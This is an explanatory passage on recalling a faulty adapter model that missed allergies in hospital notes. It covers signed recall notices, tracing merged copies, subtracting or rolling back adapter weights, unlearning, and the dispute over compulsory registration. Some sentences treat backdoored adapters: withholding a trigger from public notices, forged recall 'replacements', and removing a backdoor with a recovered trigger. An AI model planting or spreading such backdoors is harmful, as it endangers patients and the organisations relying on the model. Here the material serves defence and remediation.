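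Birch's hospital first marks the hash of version 3 as revoked in the registry. It leaves its signing key valid, because the key is still safe and revoking it would cast doubt on every other adapter the hospital has signed. It then uses its transfer log to send each importer a notice with the hash, a description of the fault, steps to reproduce the fault and the recommended action.

The hospital has to sign the notice, since an attacker could otherwise use a false recall to trick forty organisations into installing a malicious "replacement". If the fault is a backdoor, the hospital should keep the trigger out of any public announcement until importers have had time to remove the adapter. A public announcement is still necessary if anyone could download the file anonymously, because the hospital can't identify those users from the log.

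Doctors also need a list of the notes the adapter processed, so they can check whether a missing allergy affected a patient's treatment. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 20 of the AI Act will require a provider whose system breaks them to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to inform the organisations using it. That duty applies to the whole system, so it would fall on the provider of Alder's system, but not automatically on Birch's hospital.

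The log of direct transfers may not identify every organisation with the fault. If three of the twelve organisations shared their merged models with 25 others, 65 organisations have the fault, and Birch's hospital knows of only 40. The three have to pass on the notice to those 25. If each organisation in a chain has a 90% chance of passing it on, a notice that must pass through three arrives only 73% of the time (0.9³).

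Searching a registry for every packet that lists version 3 as a parent can shorten the chain. For the recall, each merged model's record must also list the method and strength of the merge, any training that followed, and everyone who received the result. The search covers only that registry, however, and Reid and colleagues note that no standards body has brought registry operators together to coordinate a rollback. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a service that others depend on.

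### Removing the adapter

The 28 organisations with a separate file can unload it and restart the model. They should also delete caches and memories that the model produced while using the file, or the fault could persist there. Returning to version 2 would bring back its errors in drug doses. The base model alone has neither fault but may do the job badly, as it did in the Yale New Haven test. Some hospitals would need staff to read the notes until Birch's hospital released a tested version 4.

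For the twelve that merged the adapter, the remedy depends on what they did next. With W₀ as the original weights and *s* as the strength of the merge, the merged weights are:

W = W₀ + *s*BA

An organisation that made no further changes can reload its saved copy of W₀. If it has lost the copy, it can subtract *s*BA from the merged weights, provided it still has the same adapter file and knows *s*. The result may differ slightly from W₀ because of rounding.

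Subtracting the adapter is less reliable if the merged model has since been trained further. Suppose the adapter raised one weight from 1.00 to 1.30, and the organisation then trained the merged model on its own notes, which lowered the weight to 1.10. Subtracting the adapter's 0.30 now gives 0.80, a value that no training run produced for a model without the adapter. The later training had partly corrected for the adapter, and that correction remains after the adapter is removed. It is safer to restore a copy from before the merge and repeat the later training.

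| How the organisation used the adapter | What it needs to have kept | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate file | A record of which models load it | Unload it and clear caches and memories |
| Merged, with no later training | The original model, or the adapter and merge settings | Reload the original, or subtract the adapter |
| Merged, then trained further | A copy from before the merge, and the later training data | Roll back and repeat the training |
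| Merged, then used to write training data for a second model | A record of the examples it wrote | Roll back the second model too, and retrain it without those examples |

An organisation without these copies might try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned something. Exact unlearning is possible if the developer planned for it. For example, the developer can train several smaller models on separate parts of the data and combine their answers. If one part turns out to be bad, only the model trained on it needs retraining. An organisation that has already trained a single model on all the data can't do this.

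Approximate unlearning instead trains the finished model against the unwanted behaviour or edits the weights that seem to cause it. It takes much less compute than full retraining and can work when the fault is well understood. Khilar, for example, used a recovered trigger word to remove a backdoor.

To check that a repaired model no longer misses allergies, an organisation could test it on thousands of notes known to have caused the fault. A good result would show that the model now handles similar notes, but it might still miss allergies in notes of another kind. Unlearning also doesn't correct wrong answers already in patients' records or fix other models trained on those answers. A hospital with a clean earlier copy of the model should therefore prefer rollback.

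### The dispute over compulsory registration

The strongest practical argument for compulsory registration and signing is that recalls would be faster. If every download of Birch's adapter were linked to a verified organisation, Birch's hospital could warn all the direct importers on the same day. Injured patients could also identify the adapter's maker more easily. Voluntary schemes miss people with a reason to stay anonymous, and the low use of Hugging Face's signing feature suggests that many honest developers don't bother either.

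The main objection is the burden on small developers. Signing takes seconds, but a student who shares an adapter might also have to prove their identity, keep records for years, answer recall notices and risk a lawsuit. Some would probably stop sharing. EU lawmakers have taken similar concerns seriously. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the 2026 amendment simplifies the duties of smaller organisations.

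Gomes argues that restricting open models can move their use to places with less oversight. In a 2025 Gartner survey, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is only indirect evidence against registration, which, unlike a ban, still lets developers share a model. Gomes also lists provenance registries among the useful safeguards.

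Neither side appears to have direct evidence on how compulsory registration would affect the recall or sharing of AI models. Registration would not stop an attacker who used a shell company, and a national law would be hard to enforce against a sender abroad. Automation could reduce the burden without a mandate, as Let's Encrypt did for websites. Model hubs could do the same by signing every upload by default.

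A narrower law could put the duty on receivers. Anyone could still publish an unsigned adapter, but a hospital could not use it in patient care until someone had registered its hash and accepted responsibility for it. This would make recalls easier where mistakes can injure people. A hospital that wanted a student's adapter could test it and register it in its own name. Small clinics would probably have to rely on a large hospital or a model hub to do this for them, which would give those organisations considerable power over which adapters are used in patient care.
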